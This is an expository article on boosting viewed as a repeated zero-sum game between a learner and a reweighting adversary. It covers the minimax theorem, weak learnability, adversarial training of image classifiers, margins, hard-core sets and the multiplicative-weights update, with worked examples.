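# Boosting as a Game Between a Learner and the Data Distribution, and Its Relation to Adversarial Training

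## Zero-sum games, weak learners and adversarial examples

Boosting is a machine learning method that builds an accurate classifier out of many barely accurate ones. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm chooses this rule using training examples, which are inputs with known labels. Boosting runs one learning algorithm many times, each time putting more weight on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then combines all the classifiers by a vote. Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network, to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. During training, an attack procedure alters each input to cause a mistake, and the network trains on the altered inputs. Both methods set a learner that tries to minimize errors against an opponent that tries to maximize them, a kind of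 contest that mathematicians studied before either method existed.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A matrix game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the entry where they cross is the row player's loss. The game is zero-sum if the column player's aim is to make that loss as large as possible. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use rock, paper, scissors as their example. They score a win for the row player as 0, a tie as 1/2 and a defeat as 1:

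| Row player's loss | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A single row or column is a pure strategy. A player may also choose at random, and a probability distribution over the possible moves is a mixed strategy. If the row player uses the distribution $P$ and the column player uses $Q$, the row player's expected loss in a game with table $M$ is

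$$M(P,Q)=\sum_{i,j}P(i)\,M(i,j)\,Q(j).$$

A best response is a strategy that minimizes expected loss against a fixed strategy of the opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper, with an expected loss of 3/8, compared with 1/2 for rock and 5/8 for scissors. The expected loss of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected losses of its pure strategies, so mixing cannot improve on paper here, and some pure strategy is always among the best responses.

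Now suppose that one player has to announce a strategy before the other moves. With pure strategies this is ruinous: whoever announces "rock" meets paper. But a row player who announces "each throw with probability 1/3" has an expected loss of exactly 1/2 against every reply, and a column player who announces the same thing holds the row player to exactly 1/2 as well. Going first no longer costs anything. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that this is true of every zero-sum game with finitely many moves, which is the minimax theorem:

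$$\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)=\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)=v.$$

On the left the row player commits first and the column player responds; in the middle the order is reversed. The number $v$ is the value of the game, the expected loss when both sides play optimally. The row player has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected loss at or below $v$ whatever the column player does, and the column player has one that keeps it at or above $v$ whatever the row player does. A player who moves second, knowing the other's strategy, can clearly do at least as well as one who moves first. The surprising part is that this knowledge gives no advantage when players may randomize. For games with infinitely many moves, the equality needs further conditions. A common version, which *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses, requires convex and compact strategy sets and a payoff that is convex in one player's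 choice and concave in the other's.

An optimal strategy is not always within reach, and it is not always what a player should want. Freund and Schapire point out that the table may be unknown, or too large for linear programming, the standard way to solve such a game. The opponent may also be less than fully hostile, so that a loss well below $v$ is there for the taking. None of this has a remedy in a single round, but over many rounds a player can learn. The yardstick is regret, the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight:

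$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P_t,Q_t)-\min_P\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P,Q_t).$$

Suppose an opponent throws rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times over 100 rounds. A player who mixes evenly has an expected loss of 50, which matches the minimax guarantee. Playing paper every time would have given a loss of 35. The even mixture is optimal in von Neumann's sense, but its regret here is 15, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret method drives this per-round average to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Freund and Schapire give a no-regret method that works without the table and needs only the loss each row would have had in each round, once that round is over.

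### From slightly better than chance to accurate

The opponent in boosting acts through weights on the training examples. Hsu (2020), in *Boosting*, a set of lecture notes, takes $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with labels $+1$ or $-1$ and gives them non-negative weights $p_i$ that add up to 1. The weighted training error of a classifier $h$ is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong:

$$\text{err}_p(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

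With equal weights, the weighted error is the ordinary share of mistakes. A classifier that errs on two examples out of ten then has error 0.2, but if those two examples carry half of the total weight, its error is 0.5, no better than a coin flip. By shifting weight onto the misclassified examples, an opponent can remove any imperfect classifier's advantage over random guessing.

A weak learner is a procedure that, for every weighting of the examples, returns a classifier with weighted error at most $1/2-\gamma$, where $\gamma>0$ is a fixed number called the edge. (Hsu's "advantage" is $2\gamma$.) The procedure may return a different classifier for each weighting, so no single classifier has to do well on all of them.

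Boosting came out of a theoretical question about what computers can learn efficiently. In the model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, examples are drawn from an unknown probability distribution. An algorithm learns a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class and every distribution, it finds a classifier with error below any target $\varepsilon$, with high probability and in reasonable time. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant also considered weak learning, which only requires the classifier to beat random guessing by a small amount that may shrink as the problem grows. They used this definition to show that some classes are hard to learn even weakly. An efficient weak learner for Boolean formulas would break the RSA cryptosystem, so learning them accurately must be at least as hard. In the late 1980s, they left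 open whether every weakly learnable class can also be learned to any accuracy.

*Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project by Kearns (1988), uses a small example to show why running a weak learner many times and taking a majority vote can fail. There are five yes/no variables, and the true rule is that the first one is "yes". Four kinds of positive example occur, with probabilities 0.51, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.01. The learner starts by requiring "yes" on all five variables, drops a requirement whenever a positive example violates it, and stops as soon as its rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. A typical run sees the most common kind first, drops one requirement, and stops because its rule now accepts 51% of the positive examples. Only the rarest kind violates the requirement on the fifth variable, and at least 99% of runs stop with that requirement still in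 place. The majority vote therefore almost surely rejects the rarest kind, and its error stays at 0.01 or more even with more runs on the same distribution.

Kearns also showed that the words "every distribution" are essential to the definition. Under a cryptographic assumption, he constructed a case where one percent of the positive examples and one percent of the negative ones are trivial to recognize, and the rest are computationally indistinguishable from each other. A learner can do slightly better than chance by classifying the easy examples correctly and guessing at random on the others, but no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than that. A slight advantage on one distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that an efficient algorithm can reach high accuracy on it. Any proof that weak learners can become accurate must use their success on other distributions.

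Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, found such a proof and answered the question with yes: a class is weakly learnable if and only if it is learnable to any accuracy. Suppose the learner's error is at most $a$ on every distribution. His construction takes three classifiers:

1. Run the learner on the original distribution to get $h_1$.
2. Filter the examples so that $h_1$ is right on half of them and wrong on half, which destroys its advantage, and run the learner again to get $h_2$.
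3. Keep only examples on which $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree, and run the learner on those to get $h_3$.

The majority vote of the three has error at most $3a^2-2a^3$, which is smaller than $a$ whenever $a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1/2. For example, an error of 0.4 falls to at most 0.352. Repeating the construction with each three-way vote as the new learner lowers the bound to 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and then 0.002. All six levels, including the first, take up to $3^6=729$ runs of the original learner. Schapire concluded that to prove a class learnable, one needs only an algorithm that is right on, say, 51% of the instances, provided it achieves this on every distribution. By the contrapositive, if a class cannot be learned to 99.9% accuracy, there is some distribution on which no learner can do even slightly better than guessing.

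Six years after Schapire's proof, which does not mention games, he and Yoav Freund recast boosting as a repeated zero-sum game. A learner picks classifiers, and an adversary picks the weights on the examples. They used von Neumann's theorem to show that a vote of the classifiers can label every training example correctly. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) credits them with reducing boosting to a problem of learning over repeated rounds.

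### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Reweighting leaves the examples themselves unchanged, but changing them exposes a different weakness. A drawing in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a neural network correctly labeling a picture of a panda, then labeling it a wombat after someone adds an almost imperceptible amount of noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they studied, they found such a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, while much smaller changes aimed at the network reduced its accuracy to zero. Many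 of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. Researchers are still studying how widespread the weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to tiny input changes because they behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon mn$, which can be large even for a tiny $\epsilon$ when there are many pixels. The three researchers used the same reasoning to design a fast attack, which computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel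 by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

To say what resisting such attacks means, one has to fix what the attacker may do. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains all the inputs that an adversary may put in place of $x$. A common choice for images is every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, which mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The robust error of a classifier is the share of examples for which some member of the perturbation set causes a mistake:

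$$\text{robust error}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y_i\}.$$

Since $x$ belongs to $U(x)$, the robust error is at least as high as the ordinary error. It can be much higher, because an example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one point in $U(x)$.

Adversarial training tries to lower this quantity by training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's current loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean digits and digits perturbed by their one-step attack, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbation against the model. They noted that the procedure can be read as minimizing worst-case error or as learning to play an adversarial game.

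Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this remark into the formulation that became standard. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters, $L$ for a loss function that penalizes wrong or unsure answers, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of the data. The aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

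In adversarial training, the maximum is taken inside the average, so the adversary picks the worst allowed input for each example separately and the learner minimizes the mean of the resulting losses. If that mean is close to zero, almost no example can be successfully attacked by any allowed change to the input, including changes found by attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts at a random point of the perturbation set and repeats the step

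$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi_{U(x)}$ moves a point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) In each round of training, PGD replaces a batch of inputs by perturbed ones, and the network's parameters then take an ordinary gradient step on the replacements.

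PGD can fail to find the worst perturbation, so accuracy against it is only an upper bound on accuracy against all allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that it comes close to the worst case. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, a result they called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

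In early work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues compared their search for such examples with hard-negative mining, a practice in computer vision where one finds the training examples that a model gets wrong, shifts the training distribution towards them and trains again. They called the two "close in spirit", and hard-negative mining is nearly the same as boosting. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, argued that boosting suits adversarial problems because its inventors designed it to satisfy a minimax guarantee. Boosting has the stronger guarantee of the two methods, though, because a theorem shows how to combine a weak learner's hypotheses into a vote of any desired accuracy. The guarantee for adversarial training depends on the worst-case loss becoming small, and how small it gets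 is known only from experiments. Since both methods train against an adversary, the question is which guarantees carry over from one to the other.

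## Why beating chance on every weighting yields a perfect vote

The game-theoretic proof that a vote can label every training example correctly is a few lines long. It takes a single step, applying von Neumann's theorem to the right table, whereas Schapire's 1990 construction nested votes of three inside one another.

### The mistake matrix

Freund and Schapire call this table the mistake matrix. It has one row for every classifier that the weak learner might return and one column for every example. The entry $M(h,x)$ is 1 if classifier $h$ mislabels example $x$, and 0 otherwise. The learner picks a row to minimize the entry, and the reweighting adversary picks a column to maximize it. The weak learner may have infinitely many classifiers, but with two labels and $n$ examples they produce at most $2^n$ different rows, so the game is finite and the minimax theorem applies.

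The adversary's mixed strategy $Q$ is a weighting of the examples, and $M(h,Q)$ is the weighted error of $h$. The learner's mixed strategy $P$ is a weighting of the classifiers, and $M(P,x)$ is the total weight of the classifiers that get $x$ wrong.

The proof starts from the assumption that for every weighting $Q$, some classifier has weighted error at most $1/2-\gamma$. This covers the weighting that is worst for the learner, so

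$$\max_Q\min_h M(h,Q)\le\frac12-\gamma.$$

The left side is the value $v$ of the game, with the adversary committing first. (Answering with a single classifier instead of a mixture costs the learner nothing.) By the minimax theorem the value stays the same if the learner commits first:

$$\min_P\max_x M(P,x)=v\le\frac12-\gamma.$$

So some weighting $P^*$ of the classifiers satisfies $M(P^*,x)\le 1/2-\gamma$ for every example $x$. This means less than half of the voting weight is on the wrong label for each example, so the weighted majority vote classifies every example correctly.

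The minimax step is the only part of this argument that isn't routine. The weak learner may return a different classifier for each weighting, but the minimax theorem implies that one fixed mixture of classifiers works for every example. The theorem establishes only that this mixture exists. Finding it takes an algorithm such as multiplicative weights, which plays the game over many rounds.

Freund and Schapire credit Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov with an earlier proof of this kind, about circuits of weighted threshold gates. Complexity theorists still use the same step. *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (2026) starts from formulas that each do well on some distribution of points. It uses von Neumann's theorem to get a random mixture that does equally well at every point, then combines formulas from the mixture into one that is right everywhere.

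### Three examples and three classifiers

The smallest interesting case has three examples and three classifiers, each wrong on exactly one example:

| Mistakes | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Classifier 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Classifier 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the adversary puts weight 1/3 on each example, every classifier has error 1/3, so the learner cannot get the error below 1/3. If the learner puts weight 1/3 on each classifier, every example is misclassified with probability 1/3, so the adversary cannot get the error above 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3. Any other weighting by the adversary puts less than 1/3 on some example, and the learner could pick the classifier that errs only on that example, so equal weights are the adversary's only optimal choice. By the same reasoning, they are also the learner's only optimal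 choice. The edge is $1/2-1/3=1/6$, and the majority vote is perfect because two of the three classifiers are right on each example.

The value of the game is 1/3 even though the vote never errs, because a learner who plays the optimal strategy draws a classifier at random for each prediction and is wrong a third of the time. The majority vote rounds this random draw, so it is correct on every example where the draw is wrong with probability below 1/2. It can do better than the value of the game because it is not one of the rows of the table.

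The argument fails without the third classifier. The adversary puts weight 1/2 on each of the first two examples, both remaining classifiers have error 1/2, and their equally weighted vote ties on those two examples. But adding a classifier doesn't always help. In *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire study the three-by-three case and also a table with four examples, where four classifiers err on one example each and a fifth errs on two. The value there is 1/4, which the learner achieves by weighting the first four classifiers equally and giving the fifth no weight.

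### The best margin is a game value

The proof gives more than a correct vote, since it also bounds how clear the majority is. With two labels, the margin of an example $x$ is the voting weight on the right label minus the weight on the wrong one, which is $1-2M(P,x)$. A learner who minimizes the largest value of $M(P,x)$ therefore maximizes the smallest margin, and

$$\max_P\min_x\big(1-2M(P,x)\big)=1-2v.$$

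In the three-by-three case the best minimum margin is $1-2/3=1/3$. In general, if a weak learner has edge $\gamma$, some vote has a margin of at least $2\gamma$ on every example. *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin et al., 2004) states the same identity with entries of $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. A classifier's edge is then the weight on the examples it gets right minus the weight on those it gets wrong, which is twice the edge as defined here. The largest achievable minimum margin equals the best classifier's edge, in this notation, on the hardest weighting.

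The converse also holds, and we can prove it by averaging, without the minimax theorem. Suppose a vote with weights $P$ has margin at least $m>0$ on every example, so that $M(P,x)\le(1-m)/2$ for each $x$. For any weighting $Q$ of the examples, $M(P,Q)$ is an average of the values $M(P,x)$, so it is also at most $(1-m)/2$. $M(P,Q)$ is also an average of the voters' weighted errors $M(h,Q)$, and the smallest of these cannot exceed the average, so some voter has weighted error at most $1/2-m/2$. A procedure that tries every voter and returns the one with the lowest weighted error is therefore a weak learner with edge $m/2$.

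*On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2010) puts this in geometric terms. The answers that the $N$ available classifiers give on an example, each $+1$ or $-1$, are the coordinates of a point in $N$-dimensional space, and a weighted vote is a flat boundary through the origin. If the vote is right on every example, the boundary has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other, which is what it means for data to be linearly separable. If all three examples in the small case have the label $+1$, they become the points $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The uniform vote averages each point's coordinates and gets 1/3 for all three, which is the margin found above.

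Shalev-Shwartz and Singer prove that weak learnability and linear separability are the same property, with the margin equal to twice the edge. They credit Freund and Schapire with showing that weak learnability implies separability, and Rätsch and Warmuth with the exact relation between margin and edge, but they give a new proof that uses convex duality instead of the minimax theorem. The equivalence means that weak learnability is a stronger assumption than its name suggests. Beating chance on one weighting is easy, but a learner can beat it by a fixed amount on every weighting only if a perfect vote exists. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer call the assumption non-realistic for this reason.

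The game doesn't depend on the assumption, because it has a value whether or not that value is below 1/2. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, described prediction as a game in which one player selects an instance from the training set and the other selects a weighted combination of predictors from a finite set. He showed that the existing adaptive reweighting and combining algorithms, which he called "arcing" and which include Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost, find good strategies in this game, and he described one that converges to the optimal strategy. His experiments also suggested that large margins do not fully explain low error on new data.

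### What breaks the argument

Kearns's work showed that success on one distribution is not enough, and this is also true when that distribution puts equal weights on a training set. *Game Theory and Boosting* (Warmuth, 2009) gives an example with eleven apples, some natural and some artificial, and four rules that each compare one feature of an apple with a threshold. Under equal weights, three of the rules misclassify two apples and the fourth misclassifies four, so their errors are 18% and 36%, well below 50%. But every rule that is right about the first apple is wrong about the sixth, and vice versa. If the adversary puts half of the weight on each of these two apples, all four rules have error exactly 1/2. The value of the game is 1/2, and no vote of the four rules can be right about both apples. The vote with the best minimum margin is right about the other nine and tied on these two.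 Changing its weights slightly gives a vote that is right about ten apples but has a negative margin on the eleventh.

Contradictory labels cause the same problem more directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer consider a training set in which the same input occurs twice with opposite labels, while a vote could separate all the other examples by a large margin. Any classifier gets exactly one of the two copies right. With weight 1/2 on each copy, every classifier has error 1/2, so the weak learning assumption fails for the whole data set because of two examples. One mislabeled example can be enough to cause this, and data sets with thousands of examples usually contain some mislabeled ones.

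One remedy is to restrict the adversary. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer analyze a cap, proposed by earlier boosting researchers, that allows no example more than weight $1/k$, so the adversary must spread the weight over at least $k$ examples. They show that the largest edge guaranteed on every capped weighting (right weight minus wrong weight, as before) equals the largest value that any vote can achieve for the average of its $k$ smallest margins. If that average is positive, fewer than $k$ examples can have a margin of zero or less. With $k=1$ this is the original game. With $k$ equal to the number of examples, the adversary can only use equal weights, and the learner does best with the single most accurate classifier, so no boosting takes place. Values in between give up the guarantee of a perfect vote but tolerate some bad examples. If a vote separates all but $\nu$ of the examples with margin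 $m$, choosing $k\ge 2\nu(1+m)/m$ guarantees a margin of $m/2$ on all but $k$ examples. For 1,000 examples, two of them bad, and a margin of 0.2 on the rest, $k=24$ is enough, so at least 976 examples keep a margin of 0.1 or more.

The threshold of 1/2 matters as well. A fair coin has expected error 1/2 on every weighting, so a guarantee of 1/2 contains no information about the labels. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024), in *Of Dice and Games*, asked what takes the place of 1/2 if some mistakes cost more than others. Their answer is the value of another small game, in which the learner chooses a biased coin and the opponent chooses the mix of labels. If a false positive costs $w_+$ and a false negative $w_-$, the value is

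$$V=\frac{w_+w_-}{w_++w_-}.$$

If a false positive costs 4 and a false negative costs 1, the value of the game is 0.8. A coin that comes up "positive" one time in five achieves this expected cost on positive and negative examples alike. Any learner whose expected cost stays below 0.8 by a fixed amount on every distribution can be boosted to a cost near zero. A guarantee of 0.8 or more is no better than the coin's, so no guarantee is both better than the coin's and too weak to boost.

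This split depends on having two labels. With three labels and equal costs, random guessing has error 2/3, but an error below 2/3 is not always enough for boosting to reach zero. Suppose a learner can always rule out one of the two wrong labels but has to guess between the remaining two. Its error is 1/2 on every distribution, which beats random guessing, yet no number of repetitions will determine which of the two labels is right. Bressan and colleagues describe thresholds at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to $(k-1)/k$ for $k$ labels. Boosting can reduce a learner's error to the next threshold below its guarantee, and only a learner that starts below 1/2 can get to zero.

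In Freund and Schapire's theorem, the columns stand for all possible inputs, so the vote reproduces the true labels everywhere. In practice nobody knows the labels of all inputs, so the columns are the training examples, and the theorem guarantees a perfect vote only on those. Suppose the available classifiers include a lookup table that stores every training label and answers "no" to any other input. The value of the game is then 0 and the margin is 1, the best possible, but the classifier has learned nothing about new inputs. Any claim about new inputs needs a separate argument, such as one that limits how rich the set of classifiers may be.

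### The adversary's winning weighting

When no vote has a margin of at least $2\gamma$ on every example, the value of the game is above $1/2-\gamma$. The adversary's optimal strategy is then one fixed weighting on which every available classifier has error above $1/2-\gamma$. For the eleven apples, this is the weighting that puts half on the first apple and half on the sixth. So for any table and any $\gamma$, exactly one of two things exists: a vote that is right everywhere with margin at least $2\gamma$, or a weighting on which no available classifier beats chance by $\gamma$. (A particular weak learner may also fail because it overlooks a good classifier. The weighting is then hard for that procedure, but not for the set of classifiers as a whole.)

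Complexity theorists want hard weightings when they study how well circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, can compute a given yes/no function. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Suppose that every circuit with at most $s$ gates gets the function wrong on at least 1% of the inputs. Different circuits may err on different inputs, so it isn't obvious that any particular inputs are hard. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that some are. His hard-core lemma, as stated in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024), gives one fixed set, containing a constant share of all inputs, on which every circuit of a somewhat smaller size $s'$ is right at most a fraction $1/2+\gamma$ of the time, which is little better than guessing.

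In *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, Klivans and Servedio showed that Impagliazzo's proof is in effect a boosting algorithm. Every circuit of size $s$ errs on at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs, 1% in the example. Suppose, for contradiction, that no weighting spread over at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs is hard. Then for every such weighting, some circuit of a smaller size $s'$ beats chance by $\gamma$, so these small circuits can serve as weak classifiers. The proof starts with equal weights and collects one circuit per round. After each round, it gives full weight to inputs on which the circuits so far have no majority for the right answer, no weight to inputs with a comfortable majority, and intermediate weight to the rest. It stops once the total weight falls below the share $\delta$. Every input that the majority gets wrong has full weight, so the majority errs on less than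 a share $\delta$ of the inputs. If $s'$ is small enough, the whole vote fits into $s$ gates, which contradicts the assumption that every circuit of that size errs on at least a share $\delta$. A hard weighting therefore exists, and a probabilistic argument turns it into a hard set.

Impagliazzo's paper also contains a proof by Noam Nisan that uses the minimax theorem directly, and the capped game shows why it works. Let $k$ be $\delta$ times the number of inputs. If some small circuit beats chance on each weighting that puts at most $1/k$ on any input, then some mixture of small circuits has a positive average over its $k$ smallest margins. Its vote is therefore wrong on fewer than $k$ inputs, which is again too few. The mixture may involve an enormous number of circuits, but a modest random sample of them votes almost as well. The two proofs differ in how much smaller than $s$ the circuits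 have to be. In Impagliazzo's, the size is reduced by a factor of order $\delta^2\gamma^2$, and $\delta^2$ alone is 1/10,000 when $\delta=0.01$. In Nisan's, the reduction depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. Klivans and Servedio used other boosting algorithms in Impagliazzo's argument and removed most of its loss as well, with a slightly smaller hard set.

If a hard-core set contains a share $\rho$ of the inputs and small circuits do barely better than chance on it, their errors on this set alone make up nearly $\rho/2$ of all inputs. A function that some small circuit computes correctly on 99% of inputs therefore cannot have a hard-core set much larger than 2% of the inputs. For a function on which every small circuit errs on at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, Impagliazzo's proof gave a hard-core set containing a share $\delta$. Thomas Holenstein later reached $2\delta$, which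 is the best possible, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains.

Blanc and colleagues proved that the loss in circuit size is unavoidable, not just an artifact of proofs that build one large circuit out of many small ones. They start with the majority function on $k$ bits, which outputs whatever most of the bits are. On any set that contains a fixed share of the inputs, some single bit agrees with the majority slightly more than half the time, with an advantage $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. But a rule that reads only half of the bits agrees with the majority on less than 80% of all inputs, so high accuracy takes a number of bits proportional to $k$, or about $1/\gamma^2$. A counting argument extends this from bits to circuits. For some functions, circuits smaller than $s$ by a factor of order $\gamma^2$ beat chance by $\gamma$ on every large set, but no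 circuit of size $s$ is right on more than 99% of the inputs.

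## How repeated play finds the vote

The minimax theorem guarantees that a perfect vote exists, but a booster has to find it without the complete mistake matrix. The booster sends the weak learner a weighting of the examples and gets back one classifier, so after $T$ calls it has seen at most $T$ rows of the matrix. Freund and Schapire solve this by playing the game over many rounds with their no-regret method.

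### Swapping the players

The no-regret method keeps a weight for every row of the table, and in the mistake matrix the rows are classifiers. Applied directly, it gives an algorithm for online prediction, where examples arrive one at a time. In each round the algorithm draws a classifier according to the weights, predicts with it, and then lowers the weight of every classifier that was wrong about the example. In boosting, all the examples are available from the start, and the booster has to weight the examples rather than the classifiers in each round.

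Freund and Schapire therefore exchange rows and columns. Since the row player always minimizes, they also replace each entry $M(h,x)$ by $1-M(h,x)$, and they call the result the dual game. Its rows are examples, its columns are classifiers, and an entry is 1 if the classifier is right about the example. The row player, who wants small entries, is now the reweighting adversary. The boosting algorithm plays this side with the no-regret method. The weak learner plays the other side and answers each weighting with a classifier whose weighted accuracy is at least $1/2+\gamma$. The classifier doesn't have to be a best response.

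### The multiplicative update and its bound

At first every one of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$. When the weak learner returns the classifier $h_t$, the boosting algorithm updates the weights by

$$p_{t+1}(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{Z_t}\times\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } h_t(x_i)=y_i,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and $Z_t$ rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After $T$ rounds the algorithm outputs the simple majority vote of $h_1,\dots,h_T$.

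Let $a_t$ be the weighted accuracy of $h_t$, which is the adversary's loss in round $t$. Let $k_i$ be the number of classifiers that are right about example $i$, which is the loss the adversary would have had by keeping all the weight on that example. If $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln n/T})$, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T a_t\;\le\;\min_i\frac{k_i}{T}+\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T},$$

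whatever classifiers the weak learner returns. So $\Delta_T$ bounds the adversary's regret per round, and it goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The proof tracks the total weight. Leave out the rescaling and start every example at weight 1, so that example $i$ ends with weight $\beta^{k_i}$. In round $t$ the update multiplies a share $a_t$ of the total by $\beta$, so the total shrinks by the factor $1-(1-\beta)a_t$. A single weight cannot exceed the total, which gives

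$$\beta^{k_i}\le n\prod_{t=1}^T\big(1-(1-\beta)a_t\big).$$

Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-z)\le -z$ turns this into

$$\sum_{t=1}^T a_t\le\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}\,k_i+\frac{\ln n}{1-\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is close to 1, the factor in front of $k_i$ is also close to 1, but the last term is large. The value of $\beta$ given above balances these two effects.

The number of rounds now follows in one step. Each $a_t$ is at least $1/2+\gamma$, so every example has

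$$\frac{k_i}{T}\ge\frac12+\gamma-\Delta_T.$$

Once $\Delta_T<\gamma$, more than half of the classifiers are right for each example, so the vote is right on all of them. Freund and Schapire set $T=\lceil 4\ln(n)/\gamma^2\rceil$, which makes $\Delta_T$ at most $\gamma/\sqrt2+\gamma^2/4$ and therefore smaller than $\gamma$. With an edge of 0.1, this is 2,764 rounds for 1,000 examples and only about twice as many, 5,527, for a million. Halving the edge, however, would quadruple the number of rounds.

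Nothing in this argument uses the minimax theorem. In fact, Freund and Schapire derive a new proof of the theorem from the same bound. Let the row player use the no-regret method in any matrix game with losses between 0 and 1, let the column player give a best response $Q_t$ to each $P_t$, and let $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ be the averages of their strategies over $T$ rounds. Then

$$\max_Q M(\bar P,Q)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(P_t,Q_t)\le\min_P M(P,\bar Q)+\Delta_T.$$

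The first inequality holds because no fixed $Q$ does better against $P_t$ than $Q_t$ does, and the second is the regret bound. The order of moves can therefore change the value of the game by at most $\Delta_T$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. The column player can always respond with a pure strategy, so $\bar Q$ mixes at most $T$ pure strategies. In boosting, a few thousand classifiers are therefore enough even if the weak learner has billions to choose from.

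### Average strategies and latest strategies

The game with three examples and three classifiers, each wrong about one example, is small enough to play by hand. Take $\beta=1/2$ and a weak learner that returns the classifier with the lowest error, or the first of them if there is a tie. In the first round it returns classifier 1, which is wrong about example 1. The update halves the other two weights from 1/3 to 1/6, and dividing by the new total of 2/3 gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The game continues like this:

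| Round | Weights of the examples | Classifier returned | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

After three rounds, each classifier has one vote, so the majority vote is already perfect, although the general formula gives 159 rounds for this game. The weights are also back where they started, and the same three rounds repeat forever.

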